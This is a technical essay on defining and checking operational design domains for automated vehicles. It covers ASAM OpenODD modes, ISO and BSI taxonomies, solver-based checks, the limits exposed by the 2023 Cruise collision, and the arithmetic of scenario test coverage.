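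ISO also allows time limits, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. Checking this limit requires knowing how long the heavy rain has lasted, as well as the current rainfall rate, so the writer has to add an attribute for that duration. With this attribute, a program can again decide from the current values alone whether conditions are inside the domain.

In the concept paper, ASAM requires a binary boundary, so even an uncertain or "fuzzy" situation must be classified as inside or outside the domain. The language would also let a statement call an external function, for example to keep the car below 95% of the local speed limit. Anyone checking that rule needs the function as well as the file, and two companies with different speed-limit databases could get different answers from the same statement.

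A binary boundary can also come from graded measurements. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build a domain from recorded data and test the method on an aviation case. Each recorded situation that belongs to the domain gets an affinity function, which equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. A formula combines these into an overall affinity between 0 and 1:

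α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

If two recorded situations give a new one affinities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the others contribute nothing, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The new situation is inside the domain if this total reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold using data they held back, with a documented limit on how often it may wrongly exclude a situation. They also shrink the affinity functions until every recorded situation known to be outside the domain falls below the threshold.

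This method can find curved boundaries and dependencies between conditions that no expert wrote down. But it derives the domain from recorded data, while SAE International defines a domain as the conditions the designers intended the system for. A developer using the method would still need to show that the system was built for the conditions it found.

### What a broad term includes

A domain statement can use attributes from any level of the tree. Under ISO's inheritance rule, a developer who names a parent attribute also claims all its predefined sub-attributes. A developer who lists "rainfall" without a limit therefore claims every class of rain, which in BSI's 2020 classification includes cloudbursts of more than 100 mm/h.

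ISO gives the example of an ADS that can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm/h. Its developer has to state that limit, because "rainfall" alone would also cover rain at least forty times as heavy. This rule helps a city official, who can hold the developer to everything the term covers, but it also means that a developer who leaves out detail can easily claim more than the system can handle.

If a domain statement includes a zone, such as a port or a geofenced part of a city, everything inside the zone belongs to the domain unless the developer explicitly excludes it. If a shuttle company draws a boundary around a town centre and forgets to exclude a level crossing, the crossing is part of the domain. ISO also allows a developer to exclude a whole zone and then list exceptions.

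### Attributes that the statement leaves out

If a statement mentions neither an attribute nor its parent, inheritance cannot determine whether that attribute is in the domain. The text version of the Capri shuttle's domain, for example, left out ice and potholes. ASAM's concept paper gives each domain a global mode for such cases. Anything in the taxonomy that the statement leaves out is outside the domain in restrictive mode and inside it in permissive mode. Restrictive mode would exclude ice from the shuttle's domain, as its checklist does, while permissive mode would include it.

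The only compulsory parts of a domain under this proposal are the mode and a reference to a taxonomy. A domain with just these two parts includes the whole taxonomy in permissive mode and nothing in restrictive mode.

The names can be confusing because they describe how each mode treats anything not listed, rather than how the list is worded. A list of things that a vehicle may do belongs to restrictive mode, even though it sounds permissive, because everything else is forbidden.

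The choice of mode matters most when someone adds to the taxonomy later.

| Status of the attribute | Restrictive mode | Permissive mode |
|---|---|---|
| In the taxonomy, but the statement leaves it out | Outside | Inside |
| Missing from the taxonomy | Outside | Outside |
| New in the taxonomy, and the statement has not changed | Outside | Inside |

ASAM illustrates this with a taxonomy that has four classes of rain: low, medium, heavy and thunderstorm. Suppose a developer writes a permissive domain that excludes heavy rain and thunderstorms. Cloudbursts are outside the domain because they are not in the taxonomy, and the developer has no term to exclude them with. If a new edition of the taxonomy adds cloudbursts as a fifth class, the statement does not exclude them, so they are inside the domain by default, even though nobody has edited the statement or tested the vehicle in a cloudburst.

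Restrictive mode excludes the new class if the statement lists low and medium rain separately. But if the statement allows "rainfall" as a whole, the new class may inherit that permission. ASAM's rules for the two modes do not cover this case. ISO's rule applies to "predefined" sub-attributes, which suggests that later additions do not count, but a program can apply the rule only if the edition the writer used is identified. A domain statement should therefore specify the exact version of its taxonomy, and a developer who moves to a new edition should review the whole statement.

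ASAM recommends restrictive mode as the global default but accepts that permissive mode can be useful for wide domains. It advises giving numerical limits in either mode. For example, a permissive domain with no limit on lane width could include lanes 1.5 m wide, which are too narrow for an ordinary car. Restrictive mode is also better suited to conditions that no taxonomy contains, because nobody can design a system specifically for a condition they did not foresee.

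Ordinary logic behaves like permissive mode. A formula that does not mention ice gives the same result whether or not there is ice, so the four-rule domain above permits driving on ice. Shakeri adopts this as his "permissive assumption", under which a specification allows all values of any attribute it leaves out. To apply restrictive mode, software must find every attribute missing from the statement and add a rule that excludes it.

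### Combining domains

A developer may want to build a large domain from smaller ones. In ASAM's example, one domain covers highways in sunshine at up to 130 km/h, and another covers urban roads in sunshine or rain at up to 50 km/h. A system that can handle both has the union of the two domains. But merging their lists of permitted roads, weather and speeds would also permit highways in the rain and 130 km/h in town. ASAM avoids this by attaching the weather and speed conditions to each type of road, so that rain is permitted only on urban roads, where the maximum speed is 50 km/h.

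Other combinations need an intersection, in which all the conditions must hold at once. In another of ASAM's examples, one domain excludes storms, a second allows no more than light rain, and a third excludes snow. A system with all three limits can drive only where the domains overlap. One of the trial syntaxes correctly combines them with "and". The other gives "union" as an alternative, on the grounds that the three domains have no overlap. A literal union would permit driving in a storm as long as it was not snowing. The writer probably meant to merge three parts of the tree, which is a different operation. A standard has to define these words exactly, because otherwise two programs could combine the same files into different domains.

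### Comparing a city with a vehicle

Before deployment, a developer should compare the vehicle's domain with the requirements of the place where it will drive. ASAM gives an example using a "City ODD", which in ISO's terms is a target operational domain.

| Condition | City | Vehicle | Conditions the vehicle lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Sun, rain, fog, snow | Sun, rain | Fog, snow |
| Traffic density | Low, medium, high | Low, medium | High |
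| Road users | All except lorries | All except cyclists | Cyclists |
| Speed | Up to 60 km/h | Up to 50 km/h | None, according to ASAM |
| Roads | Urban roads, ramps, highway exits and entries | Urban roads | Not discussed |

A program can test whether the vehicle's domain covers the city's by searching for a situation that the city's statement allows and the vehicle's does not. A foggy street is one such situation, and one is enough, so ASAM concludes that the vehicle may not drive itself in this city. Lorries do not affect the result, because the vehicle can handle them but the city does not expect any.

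A program comparing the two trees might not produce the same list of differences. ASAM interprets the city's speed as the speed of surrounding traffic and the vehicle's speed as its own maximum, so a vehicle that drives at 50 km/h is acceptable if it can cope with others doing 60. But both trees put "speed" under traffic, so the program would report a gap. It also could not determine whether the vehicle can cope with the faster traffic.

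The mode has to be explicit because it can change which roads a domain includes. The vehicle's tree contains no ramps or highway exits. In restrictive mode that would be another gap, but in permissive mode the vehicle's domain would include them. ASAM's comparison uses both defaults, and a human reader switches between them without thinking. It treats fog as outside the vehicle's domain because the weather list leaves it out, but the list of road users contains only "not cyclists", which makes sense only if everyone else is included.

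Christensen and colleagues instead propose calling two domains similar if both produce the same set of outputs, apart from negligible sets of inputs. In their example, the first domain consists of pairs of non-negative numbers whose sum is at most 2, and the output is that sum. The second consists of single numbers from 0 to 2, and the output is the number itself. Both produce every value from 0 to 2, so they count as similar. The definition deliberately ignores what the conditions mean, so it is unsuitable for the city, which needs to know whether the vehicle can handle fog.

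### From the concept paper to OpenODD 1.0.0

ASAM (2022) published the concept paper on 1 February 2022, partly to help authorities determine whether a vehicle may drive in their area. In August 2022, ASAM started a project to turn the paper into a standard. ASAM planned a public review for January 2024, but experts were still reviewing the release candidate in February 2025, two months before the standard was published.

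The concept paper is not reliable as a manual because it contains two competing syntaxes, and some examples mean different things in each. A T-junction domain requires left-hand traffic in one version and excludes it in the other. Another example is meant to limit an ADS to 40 km/h in heavy fog, but the last line of one version rules out low speeds in heavy fog. A third defines "too cold" as below 20°C in the first syntax and below −20°C in the second. All of these could be valid input for a program, which could not determine which version the engineers wanted.

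The released standard replaces this with a data model that does not depend on any one file format. According to ASAM's summary, users can write a domain in YAML (a plain-text format of indented lists), in a table such as a spreadsheet, or in the language of OpenSCENARIO, ASAM's standard for describing scenarios, and translate it between formats. One of the trial syntaxes was based on the OpenSCENARIO language. The summary does not list the query-like syntax with "SUITABLE" and "UNSUITABLE".

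Version 1.0.0 keeps the concept paper's main structural ideas, which are taxonomies and modular rules that include or exclude conditions. *Welcome to the OpenODD DSL Documentation*, the manual for an editor based on the standard, also describes domain modules made of logical conditions, and the editor saves taxonomies and modules as separate YAML files. ASAM's summary of the release does not mention the restrictive and permissive modes, so developers would need to check the specification to learn whether the concept paper's default still applies.

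Companies have begun to use the standard. At an ASAM seminar in 2026, Andreas Richter of Volkswagen described the standard's implementation at MOIA America, the carmaker's autonomous-mobility affiliate, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

### Checking a domain with a solver

A YAML file is easy to read, but a program still has to turn it into logic. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) automates this step. It takes one file for the domain and another for the current situation, and translates both into SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers. A solver is a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas all true. Z3, the solver used here, returns "SAT" if such values exist and "UNSAT" if they do not.

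The main example is a parking assistant whose domain has three modules. The first describes the supported conditions, a parking lot that is more than 12 m long and has a curve. The second describes the unsupported conditions, a surface with a puddle or snow on it and a parking location on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The third requires the first module to be true and the second to be false.

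In the test situation, the lot is 13 m long and has a curve, snow covers the surface, and the location is on the shoulder. The first module is true because 13 is more than 12 and there is a curve. The second is also true because the surface and location match. The combined module is therefore false, and Z3 returns "UNSAT". If the user selects only the first module, the result is "SAT", so choosing the wrong module can make an unsuitable situation look acceptable.

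VeriODD can also check a domain without a situation. "UNSAT" then means that the rules contradict each other, so no situation can satisfy them. The check is useful but weak, because a domain passes if it permits a single situation, even if it is much narrower or wider than its writer intended.

Rafie and colleagues ran 145 unit tests that compared the tool's output with an expected translation. They also tried the tool on confidential material from a carmaker and report that it worked as intended. To measure speed, they checked between 10 and 5,000 situations against one domain with six variables and another with 1,000. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. These results are good evidence that the translation works and can handle large domains, but they cannot show that a domain file matches what its engineers meant. The tool's input format does not yet fully match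 OpenODD's.

A missing value can let a vehicle pass the check when it is outside its domain. If the parking assistant has no reading for the surface and the file leaves it out, Z3 can assign any surface. It can then return "SAT" by assigning dry asphalt, even if the ground is covered with snow. "SAT" here means only that some possible surface would put the vehicle inside its domain. A safer test would check whether any possible surface would put it outside. The generated script also treats the surface as free text, so it would not match "snowy" with the excluded value "snow_covered", and the vehicle would pass.

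### Checking the statement itself

Engineers can catch many such errors when they write the file. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns ISO 34503's taxonomy into a template written in Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files. The template specifies each value's type, permitted range and sometimes a default. Developers fill it in to define their own domain, and Pkl can convert the result into YAML or other common formats.

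For example, the developer must choose right-hand or left-hand as the direction of travel, because the template has no default. The template also caps the speed limit at 30. When Skoglund and colleagues entered 31, Pkl rejected the file and reported the rule and the line where the error occurred. This template checks whether the domain statement is well formed, while VeriODD checks whether a situation fits a domain.

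Skoglund and colleagues judged their approach against eight criteria of their own and found that it fully met five. It partly met the other three, which were human readability, the management of safety requirements, and support for running tests. The Pkl version does not link directly to the taxonomy, so someone has to make sure each term keeps its original meaning. They did not provide a method for comparing two domains, which they left to future work.

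The template supports only restrictive domains, but it can also fill in default values for attributes that the developer leaves out. For example, a missing lane width becomes 2.7 m. The defaults save work, but anyone reading a short domain file also has to read the template to know what domain the file defines.

One of the example outputs gives the lane width as 2.8 m without specifying whether this is an exact width or a minimum, so a program could not determine whether a lane 3 m wide is inside the domain. A vehicle's domain would normally have a range of widths, and ASAM points out that limiting an attribute to one exact value rarely makes sense in an ODD. The template has a range, from 2.7 to 3.2 m, but this only limits the number a developer may enter.

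## Can the list of attributes be complete?

A default such as restrictive mode determines what happens to attributes that a domain statement leaves out, but only if the taxonomy already includes them. SAE's engineering article *The Key to AV Safety is ODD* (2020) ties truly safe automated driving to an "exhaustive list" of the conditions a vehicle might encounter. In the standards, by contrast, ISO accepts that every practical ODD definition leaves something out, and BSI calls its taxonomy a minimum. BSI also describes its environmental attributes as "many of those with the highest expected impact", which implies that it left some out.

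*Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance from the University of York, warns that an omitted condition may be missed throughout the safety process and cause a hazard nobody anticipated. Hawkins finds it reassuring that the published taxonomies overlap so much, although none guarantees completeness. The overlap is weaker evidence of completeness than it seems, because AVSC drew on NHTSA's categories and ISO built on BSI's. In each case, the later group could easily have missed the same conditions as the earlier one.

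### Complete relative to a taxonomy

ASAM's concept paper distinguishes a complete taxonomy from a complete domain statement. A complete taxonomy would contain every condition that could matter on a road. ASAM considers this unattainable because driving takes place in an "open context", where nobody can specify everything beforehand. A domain statement is complete relative to a taxonomy if it places every attribute in that taxonomy inside or outside the domain. Developers can write such a statement, and a program can check that it is complete.

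Relative completeness prevents some misunderstandings. If the taxonomy contains level crossings, a complete statement for a shuttle specifies whether they are included, so the company and the city cannot make different assumptions about them.

It is easy to make a domain statement complete. In restrictive mode, any statement is automatically complete, even one that lists no conditions. A short taxonomy also makes completeness easier to achieve. If its only attribute is road type, with three values, three answers are enough. Completeness is therefore a merit in a domain statement only if the taxonomy behind it is good.

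The limit can be put exactly. Let t(s) be the attribute values that a taxonomy assigns to a situation s, and let f be the domain statement, which turns those values into "inside" or "outside". If two situations have the same values, they must get the same answer:

if t(s₁) = t(s₂), then f(t(s₁)) = f(t(s₂))

Suppose the vehicle is safe in situation s₁ and dangerous in situation s₂, but the taxonomy describes both with the same attribute values. The developer's operational design domain statement will include both situations or exclude both, however carefully it is written. The developer can separate them only by changing the taxonomy.

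### Three kinds of gap

A missing attribute is the simplest reason two different situations can have the same values. For example, without the air temperature attribute that ISO added to BSI's tree, a dry motorway at 20°C and the same motorway at −25°C can have identical descriptions, even if the cold puts frost on a sensor.

An attribute can also be present but too coarse. Koopman and Fratrik's *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* lists steel bridge joints among the possible causes of false detections. A car that brakes suddenly for these joints is safe on some bridges and dangerous on others, but BSI's taxonomy has a single attribute for bridges. More detail would help here, but it is hard to know how much to add, and Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* reports that no guidance exists on choosing the right level.

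Unforeseen combinations of attributes are a different problem, because the taxonomy already contains every term needed to exclude them. BSI tells developers to consider weather attributes together, for example a high rainfall rate with a strong breeze. A rule against that pair is easy to write once somebody thinks of it, but thirty yes-or-no attributes have more than a billion combinations, and nobody will think through them all. Engineers call some of these combinations "corner cases". In the definition that Koskinen and Barnard (2021) quote, a corner case has several conditions at extreme levels at once, although each is within its specified range.

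Accident data suggest that dangerous situations usually involve several factors. Neurohr (2021), who led the analysis of critical situations in the German VVMethods project, compared accidents with a list of "criticality phenomena", such as rain or reduced friction. About 55% of the urban accidents involved four to seven of these phenomena. One collision between a car and a pedestrian involved 16, including poor light, worn lane markings and tram rails. Another 94 accidents matched nothing on the list, either because they were irrelevant to automated vehicles or because the list was incomplete.

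These accidents involved human drivers, and the same phenomena may also coincide on many trips without accidents, so the counts do not prove that combinations cause accidents. However, they suggest that tests varying one condition at a time would resemble few real accidents.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), deals with hazards that come from performance limitations rather than faults (Rabe, 2026). For example, a camera that works as designed may still fail to detect a pedestrian against low sun. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them.

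| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Developers have to improve the system or restrict its use | Developers have to search for the scenario |
| Not hazardous | Developers have evidence that the vehicle copes | The vehicle copes, but nobody has established this |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. Much of the search is for triggering conditions, which are specific conditions in a scenario that set off a hazardous reaction by the system or prevent it from dealing with a hazard. Low sun is a triggering condition for the camera, but might have no effect on a car that uses radar for the same task. Triggering conditions depend on the system as well as the road, so a new sensor can turn a previously harmless feature of the road into a triggering condition. This is another reason no general taxonomy can list them all in advance.

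Unknown hazards and gaps in the taxonomy are separate problems. Engineers may know that drop size affects their sensors but have only rainfall rate available to specify the limit. BSI has terms for heavy rain, a strong breeze and a sharp bend, but the combination could be dangerous without anyone having discovered it.

Engineers who work through the taxonomy branch by branch tend to miss hazards that depend on an attribute it lacks. Coarse attributes can be worse because they make a hazard look as if it has been dealt with. If the motorway chauffeur passes fifty tests on bridges without steel joints, its makers may wrongly conclude that it can handle all bridges.

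### Making the list longer

Koopman and Fratrik presented their 2019 paper as a starting point for a public master list of things to validate. On various projects, they had found that the "other" conditions in simple ODD descriptions were numerous and hard to list without experience. Their list has four axes: the ODD, how the vehicle detects and responds to objects and events, its manoeuvres, and how it handles faults and limitations.

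"How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?" (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) includes several ODD factors that have no clear place in BSI's taxonomy, such as how road users customarily signal to each other, how up to date the map is, and which conditions developers expect to be rare but still within scope. Its list of objects includes street dining, funeral processions and low-flying aircraft.

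Koopman and Fratrik argue that developers must either handle every combination across the four axes or declare it outside the intended operating space. Developers can't dismiss a combination as "unlikely" without a rigorous justification, because in a large fleet unlikely things often happen to some vehicle. Yet Koopman and Fratrik describe their own list as "almost certainly incomplete", and warn that a combination can be dangerous even when developers have dealt with each of its parts. They leave open how to manage that many combinations. The list is meant, more modestly, to keep developers from overlooking problems that others in the industry already know about.

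UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, contains long lists of prompts for developers to consider rather than one fixed taxonomy. Developers have to argue in the safety case that their ODD description is complete enough for its purpose and that the vehicle remains acceptably safe when it leaves the domain. They also have to collect evidence in operation and correct the safety case when it turns out to be wrong. Developers should therefore expect gaps in the ODD and look for them. Koopman, the standard's principal technical author, told Urgent Communications in *ODD collaboration needed for autonomous-vehicle safety* that "one true set" of ODD definitions for all purposes was a long way off.

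Requiring a description to be complete enough is more realistic than demanding an exhaustive list, but assessors must judge what is enough and can disagree. They also cannot identify conditions that they have all missed.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) gave the state's utilities commission a report on the events by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Neither source is neutral, since Cruise hired both firms and Quinn Emanuel's clients also include General Motors (Smith, 2024). Koopman (2024) combined the two documents' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and noted that parts of Exponent's analysis are heavily redacted.

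The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a pedestrian entered the crossing on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds later at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath.

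The car's collision detection system wrongly registered a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, whereas it would have made an emergency stop after a frontal one. It set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph before irregular wheel rotation triggered another stop. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without investigating.

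The table compares the facts with BSI's 2020 taxonomy.

| Fact | Place in the taxonomy |
|---|---|
| City street with two lanes each way and a painted centreline | Drivable area geometry and lane specification |
| Crossroads and pedestrian crossing | Junctions and special structures |
| Night, with some street lighting | Illumination |
| Cars and a pedestrian | Traffic agent types |
| Cruise car travelling at up to 19.1 mph | Subject vehicle speed |
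| Pedestrian stopping in the next lane, and the Nissan throwing her sideways | None, because this is behaviour |
| Person lying on the road just in front of the car | Pedestrian, with no distinction by posture |
| Lane edge with the wrong label in the car's map | None |
| Car's own body blocking its lidar's view of her | None |

The facts that fit the taxonomy describe an ordinary city street at night, and a robotaxi service that excluded those conditions could hardly operate in San Francisco after dark. Nearly all the facts that explain the dragging are in the last four rows.

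Some of these omissions are deliberate. The standards describe behaviour in scenarios, so the Nissan's movement does not belong in a domain statement. The blocked lidar is a property of the vehicle, although an annex to ISO 34503 extends the ODD to "operational design conditions", which include aspects internal to the vehicle.

The pedestrian attribute is a clearer example of one that is too coarse, because it doesn't distinguish posture. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and described the defect as one that could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. Such a collision is in effect a triggering condition, but BSI's taxonomy has no term for the pedestrian's position, so a domain that includes pedestrians includes them whether they are standing or lying down.

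The map error also made the case an unforeseen combination. The car was already in the outermost lane, which met the location requirement for pulling over, but the wrong label made the system treat the place as unacceptable. According to Exponent, the car would apparently have stayed still if it had registered a frontal impact or had the right label. Koopman and Fratrik's list, published four years earlier, includes inaccurate map data and unexpected movements by people, but not a person underneath the vehicle.

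Exponent found no hardware or software faults that contributed to the collision. Koopman concludes that developers need to account for both defects in the narrower sense and functional insufficiencies, the limitations that ISO 21448 covers.

### Can developers manage an incomplete list?

Developers can reply that they do not need a complete list from the start. They can exclude whatever they have not listed, monitor what happens on the road and extend the taxonomy when they find something new. BSI expects domain definitions to develop this way, and Hawkins recommends starting with a coarse description and adding detail where experience shows it matters. This should work well for common conditions with visible effects, such as glare at a particular junction.

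A restrictive default, which puts everything unlisted outside the domain, excludes less than it seems to. Taken literally, it would exclude every street, because every street has some feature that no taxonomy contains. In practice, it excludes only conditions that somebody has named. It would not have excluded a pedestrian lying on the road, because "pedestrian" was already a permitted term.

Including posture in the taxonomy would not have fully solved the problem, because an operator cannot keep injured people off city streets the way it can keep its cars off motorways. If the domain excludes injured people, the car still needs a fallback for when it meets one. In this case the fallback was a pullover that Cruise had designed to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, and the pullover itself did some of the harm.

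Field monitoring can miss rare events. Cruise estimated in its recall report that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this defect once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over five million miles. At the estimated rate, a fleet would more likely than not drive that far without such a collision, so a clean record would have been weak evidence that the defect was absent.

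Developers can look for warning signs before anyone is hurt. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, classify methods for finding rare and unexpected situations, and Saxena, Grundt and colleagues (2025) work on searching large datasets for conditions that are not yet in the ODD. In NHTSA's investigation, Cruise identified 2,759 relevant reports, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Only five of those conflicts ended in a collision, and it is unclear whether any of the others could have shown how the car would behave with a person underneath it.

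Monitoring also depends on people reporting what they see and taking it seriously. Remote operators saw and heard parts of the Cruise collision within seconds, but Cruise apparently did not interview them until 10 October. Some staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" to dismiss the idea that the car should have tracked the pedestrian through such an event. Koopman argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

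Cruise's remedy was to change how the car responds to a collision. It told NHTSA that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Koopman similarly recommends that, after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone underneath it. Such a rule works regardless of the person's posture or how they got there, so it does not require a list of all the possibilities. The drawback is that more cars will sit stopped in traffic lanes, which had already brought Cruise heavy criticism in San Francisco.

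## What does it mean for tests to cover a domain?

Coverage is the share of a stated set of conditions, or combinations of conditions, that the tests include. If a shuttle's domain has eight types of junction and the tests include six of them, junction coverage is 75%. A developer can measure coverage of the conditions in a taxonomy even if the taxonomy is incomplete.

The 2022 draft of ISO 34503 requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the operational design domain (ODD) to analyse coverage. It sets no formula or minimum percentage, and the standard's scope excludes test procedures. Two developers could therefore both comply and report coverage figures that mean quite different things.

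### What the tester has to add

A tester has to make four decisions before a domain statement can produce a coverage figure:

1. **Bins.** A bin is one value or range of an attribute that the tester treats as a single class, such as rainfall below 2.5 mm/h.
2. **Combination depth.** The tester can count single bins, pairs of bins (light rain on a roundabout), triples, or full combinations of every attribute.
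3. **Count per bin.** One test may be enough to count a bin as covered, or the tester may require ten.
4. **Pass criterion.** A test that ends in a crash also reaches its bins, so the tester has to define success and report it separately.

Other standards in the same series help with some of these decisions. ISO 34502 (2022) gives guidance on ISO's framework for evaluating safety with scenarios. It considers scenarios that challenge perception, traffic interaction or vehicle stability, and it applies to limited-access highways, so it would suit the motorway chauffeur but not a shuttle in a park. ISO 34504 (2024) categorises scenarios and lists tags for labelling them. These tags can serve as bins for a domain that follows ISO 34503, as de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) suggest in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*.

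ISO 34505, published in June 2025, distinguishes a test scenario from a test case, which ISO defines as a set of inputs, steps, test platforms and expected results for a particular objective. The expected results are the pass/fail criteria. According to ISO's summary, the standard also describes how to evaluate coverage of requirements and of the operational domain. Most of its clauses set requirements, but the clause on coverage from executed tests contains only recommendations, so developers apparently have some freedom in how they measure this coverage.

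### Ten attributes with four values each

The choice of depth can greatly change the result. Suppose a domain has ten attributes with four bins each and permits every combination. Four tests can reach all 10 × 4 = 40 single bins if test 1 uses the first bin of every attribute, test 2 the second, and so on.

Ten attributes with four values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 pairs of values. A single test has one value for each attribute, so it covers 45 of these 720 pairs. The four tests cover 4 × 45 = 180.

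| What the tester counts | Total | Reached by four tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Pairs | 720 | 180 | 25% |
| Triples | 7,680 | 480 | 6.25% |
| Full combinations | 1,048,576 | 4 | 0.0004% |

A developer who reports "100% coverage of the ODD attributes" based on these four percentages is correct, but each value has been tested with only one value of every other attribute. If the only test in heavy rain took place at night, the vehicle has never been tested in heavy rain by day. If it fails that test, nobody can tell whether the rain or the darkness was responsible.

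In general, with k attributes of v values each, the number of combinations at depth t is

C(k, t) × vᵗ

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t attributes out of k. One test reaches C(k, t) of these combinations, so N tests can cover at most N/vᵗ of them. With four values per attribute, covering all pairs takes at least 16 tests and covering all triples takes at least 64.

Pairwise testing means choosing tests so that every pair of values occurs at least once. For the ten attributes, 28 tests are enough:

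- A standard arrangement called an orthogonal array covers every pair among five four-valued attributes in 16 tests.
- The tester reuses these 16 tests for the other five attributes by giving attribute 6 the same value as attribute 1, attribute 7 the same value as attribute 2, and so on. The only missing pairs are now those in which an attribute and its copy have different values.
- Twelve more tests supply the missing pairs. In each, attributes 1 to 5 all have one value and attributes 6 to 10 all have another, which is possible in 4 × 3 = 12 ways.

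Twenty-eight tests can replace more than a million if every failure depends on at most two conditions. Otherwise they can miss failures, because they cover at most 28/64, or 44%, of the three-value combinations. Most of the urban accidents that Neurohr analysed involved at least four factors. Covering every combination of four values would take at least 256 tests, and covering every combination of seven would take at least 16,384. Amersbach and Winner used real driving and accident data to estimate how many concrete scenarios were needed, and found that there were too many to test. They therefore proposed grouping concrete combinations into more abstract scenarios, as Schallau (2024) reports in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*.

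Coverage should be calculated from only the combinations that the domain permits. The chauffeur that may drive on country roads in any weather, but on motorways only when it is dry, has three permitted pairs of road and weather. Three tests, one for each pair, give 100% coverage. If the tester also counts wet motorways as a fourth pair, the same tests give 75%, and the tester can raise the figure only by testing the chauffeur outside its domain.

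### One test for a whole bin

Every coverage figure depends on an assumption about how the vehicle would perform between the tested points. A test takes place at one exact rainfall rate, but the tester marks a whole range of rates as covered. This is reasonable if a vehicle that passes at one rate in the range would pass at any other.

A test at 10 mm/h covers BSI's whole class of heavy rain, although a vehicle that passes it might fail at 40 mm/h. The tester could divide the class in two, but narrower bins require more tests. If each of the ten attributes had eight bins instead of four, there would be 2,880 pairs of bins instead of 720, and covering them would take at least 64 tests.

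A test with heavy rain on a roundabout also has a particular speed, light level and traffic density. Counting the pair of heavy rain and roundabout as covered in general requires an even stronger assumption, that varying these other conditions would not change the result.

Some researchers have tried to measure the error that bins introduce. Weissensteiner, Stettinger and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Design Domain-Driven Coverage for the Safety Argumentation of Automated Vehicles*, calculate coverage from the probability distribution of each scenario parameter, such as another car's speed. Each test value represents an interval, and its contribution is the probability that the parameter falls in that interval:

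Pr(a ≤ X ≤ b) = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

They add up these contributions for each type of scenario and then for the whole domain. Unlike a simple count of bins, the result depends on how often conditions occur. They choose the test values using k-means clustering, which divides data into groups and finds the centre of each. They then adjust the groups to limit the spread within each one. They tried the method on a simplified urban intersection and concluded that it needs significantly fewer scenarios.

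They also propose judging the outcome of each scenario with a risk measure that predicts where other road users will go. In their trial, it performed better than time-to-collision, a common measure of how soon two road users would collide if they kept moving as they were.

A follow-up gives more detail on the bins. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, divide a parameter's total variance into two parts:

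V = W + B

W is the average variance inside the bins, and B is the variance between the test values. Their sum is fixed, so well-spaced test values increase B and reduce W. A smaller W means the conditions in a bin are closer to the tested one. If conditions are spread evenly across a bin, halving its width cuts the variance inside it to a quarter.

They applied this to two intersection scenarios from a public dataset of recorded traffic. The parameters were another road user's speed, heading, lane position and starting delay. When they used the recorded distributions instead of assuming that all values were equally likely, they needed 83.23% fewer tests in one scenario and 75.89% fewer in the other to reach the same within-bin variance. The larger reduction came mainly from a strong correlation between heading and position, which made many combinations rare.

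Weissensteiner and Stettinger propose judging coverage and variance together. One company could claim total coverage with a few wide bins, while another reports slightly less with many narrow ones, and the second company may have the better evidence. They illustrate this with a formula for the minimum acceptable coverage, where r is the variance measure:

minimum coverage = 1 − 1/(250r + 10)

At r = 0.02 the minimum is 1 − 1/15, or 93.3%. The minimum never falls below 90%, however narrow the bins. The formula is only an example, and its constants are not based on accident data.

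They call r a "residual risk", but the name overstates what r measures, which is how far untested conditions are from tested ones, regardless of how the vehicle behaves. A camera might work perfectly down to some light level and fail just below it, in which case even a narrow bin can contain both safe and dangerous conditions. They accept that variance is a weak measure of risk. Their method can restrict single parameters but not yet combinations of them, so it could not represent a rule such as "at most 40 km/h when it is raining".

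### How many tests per bin?

Repeating a test in the same bin helps only if something about the test changes. Running an identical simulation ten times may give the same result ten times. But if the tester draws different conditions at random from the bin, they can use the number of passes to estimate a plausible upper limit on how often the vehicle fails there.

If the vehicle fails in a proportion p of the conditions in a bin, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 10%, it would pass ten tests about 35% of the time, so ten passes are weak evidence against a failure rate that high. The chance falls below 5% at 29 tests. Testing each of the 720 pairs 29 times would take at least 29 × 16 = 464 tests, even though each test counts towards 45 pairs.

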